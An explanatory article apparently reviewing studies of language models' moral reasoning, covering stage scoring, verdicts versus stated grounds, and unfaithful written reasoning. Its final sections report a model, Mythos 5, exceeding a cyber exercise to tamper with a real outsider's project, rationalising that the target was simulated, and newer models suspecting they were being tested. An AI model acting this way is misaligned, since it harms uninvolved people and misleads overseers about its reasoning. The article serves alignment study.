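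Kasat and colleagues also infer that the models weren't reasoning about the particular problem at all, because the average stage of their reasoning hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. But the models' choices varied a great deal. Nearly all broke the relevant rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, nearly all kept it in one about whether a doctor should tell the truth, and they were divided over the Heinz dilemma. Someone who applied the same few principles to every case would also give similar reasons and different verdicts.

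### Reasons at one stage and choices at another

A mismatch between reasons and choices would be more damaging, and Kasat and colleagues report one in some models. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. It was smallest in large models trained to reason at length.

Across all the models, though, reasons and choices matched fairly well. The researchers measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they correspond perfectly, and found a value of 0.61. With two equally common kinds of reason and two equally common kinds of choice, that would mean a match about 80% of the time. The real categories were less even, so this is only a rough guide to the strength of the relationship.

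The "lower-stage" choices may not be failures either. The charts of the results treat breaking the rule as the principled choice, but Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, whatever they chose. A model could coherently give a stage 5 reason for keeping a rule, for example by arguing that the doctor should tell the truth because patients have a right to know their condition. It would be incoherent to argue that a life always outweighs a druggist's property and then conclude that Heinz shouldn't steal. We can't tell from the published scores how many of the mismatches were incoherent in this way.

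Kasat and colleagues suggest a better test, using dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer is wrong. Suppose Heinz knows that the drug doesn't work on his wife's kind of cancer. "Her right to live matters more than property" sounds just as noble, but stealing the drug wouldn't save her. A model that had only learned the language of moral reasoning would probably still use that argument.

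### The same verdict on different grounds

Other researchers have compared models' reasons with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people and seven models judge 500 short cases from the ETHICS dataset. For cases about everyday wrongs, excuses and justice, the people and models also picked the reasons for their judgments from a list that included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. This is very different from Socratic questioning, because nobody had to defend the reasons they picked.

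The three strongest models gave the same verdict as the majority of the people in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as two of the people agreed with each other. The grounds matched much less well. Where judges could pick several grounds, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number two judges shared by the total number of different grounds they picked. If one picks harm and promise-keeping and the other picks harm and respect, they share one ground out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

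| | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs, overlap in grounds | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Excuses, overlap in grounds | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Excuses, same main ground | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Justice, same main ground | 73% | 65% | 76% |

The reasons a person gave overlapped with a model's only slightly less than with another person's. Low overlap is therefore normal in moral judgment, and the high overlap among the strongest models is more unusual.

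Machidon and colleagues' figures for the excuses imply that a person and a model reached the same verdict on different grounds in roughly a quarter of comparisons or more, though they don't report this share directly. The seven models matched the majority verdict on the excuses about 85% of the time on average, but a model and a person chose the same main ground only 54% of the time. The estimate allows for people who disagreed with the majority. The minimum for pairs of people is probably about the same.

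Across all the excuses, the models most often chose "morally wrong" as their reason, at 56% to 57%, while people most often chose "irrelevant", at 38%. In one case, a driver says he isn't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong". In another case, someone says he needn't walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. The people all called this irrelevant, but several models chose "morally wrong", even though there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog. People also cited promise-keeping much more often than the models did.

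Some of this may come from the ambiguity of the label "morally wrong", which could describe the excuse, the act it mentions or the failure to do one's duty. But *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) also reports a systematic difference between people's values and models', based on 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum, so the pattern probably doesn't come only from one questionnaire.

Models that judge a case on different grounds should reach different verdicts when its details change. Suppose Tom promises to drive Ana to the airport and goes to the cinema instead. A model that objects to the broken promise should withdraw its objection if Ana had released him from it. A model that objects to disrespect might give more weight to whether he apologised. Machidon and colleagues didn't vary their cases in this way, so their results can't show whether the models' grounds affected their verdicts.

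### Reasoning that didn't produce the answer

Machidon and colleagues treat the models' grounds only as stated reasons, and earlier experiments support this caution. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to pick the first option on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the order. If Haidt is right about moral judgment, people often do something similar.

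Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. For example, a note might say that a professor favours option C. If the model picks C only when the note is there, the note must have influenced it. The models seldom mentioned this influence, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says they did so less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models do seem to disclose such influences more than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which they were substantially better at this, though the comparison tested only hints that invited sycophancy.

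Researchers can also change a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake or rewording it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part they changed. *Lie to Me* summarises studies of this kind, which suggest that the same model may rely on its written reasoning for one task and hardly at all for another. Evidence that a model relies on its written reasoning for a mathematics problem is therefore poor evidence that it does so for a moral one.

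### Judging as an observer and acting as an agent

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a way to compare judgment and action without relying on the model's reasons. The model first judges, as an outside observer, which of several lettered options is right. In a separate conversation, it is placed in the situation and has to act by choosing from the same options. If the two choices differ, the model has gone against its own judgment, and researchers can detect this without knowing which option is right.

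The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied such a gap after its incident with Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, it had given the model a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to tamper with a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

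In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the episode in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the attack.

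With about four factual additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it didn't act on that conclusion during the task. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it outright not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The question may explain part of the gap. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking a model whether an attack would hurt a real person makes it consider something it often hadn't considered on its own. Socratic questioning relies on this effect, but nobody is there to ask the question when a model works alone on a long task.

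Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments even when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. It argued that a proper exercise would never send it against a stranger, so this person had to be part of the exercise. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as the task went on, without evidence for it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

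Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The others apparently condemned the attack more readily than they accepted that its target was a real person.

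Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 different simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5. When the models held back, Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. An evaluator who counted only attacks would give both models the same credit for those runs, although Mythos 5 might well have attacked if it had been easier. The models' written reasoning may be incomplete, but the attack counts don't depend on it.

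Opus 5.5, a newer model, never tried to attack an outsider. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are more reluctant to harm outsiders or just better at recognising a test.
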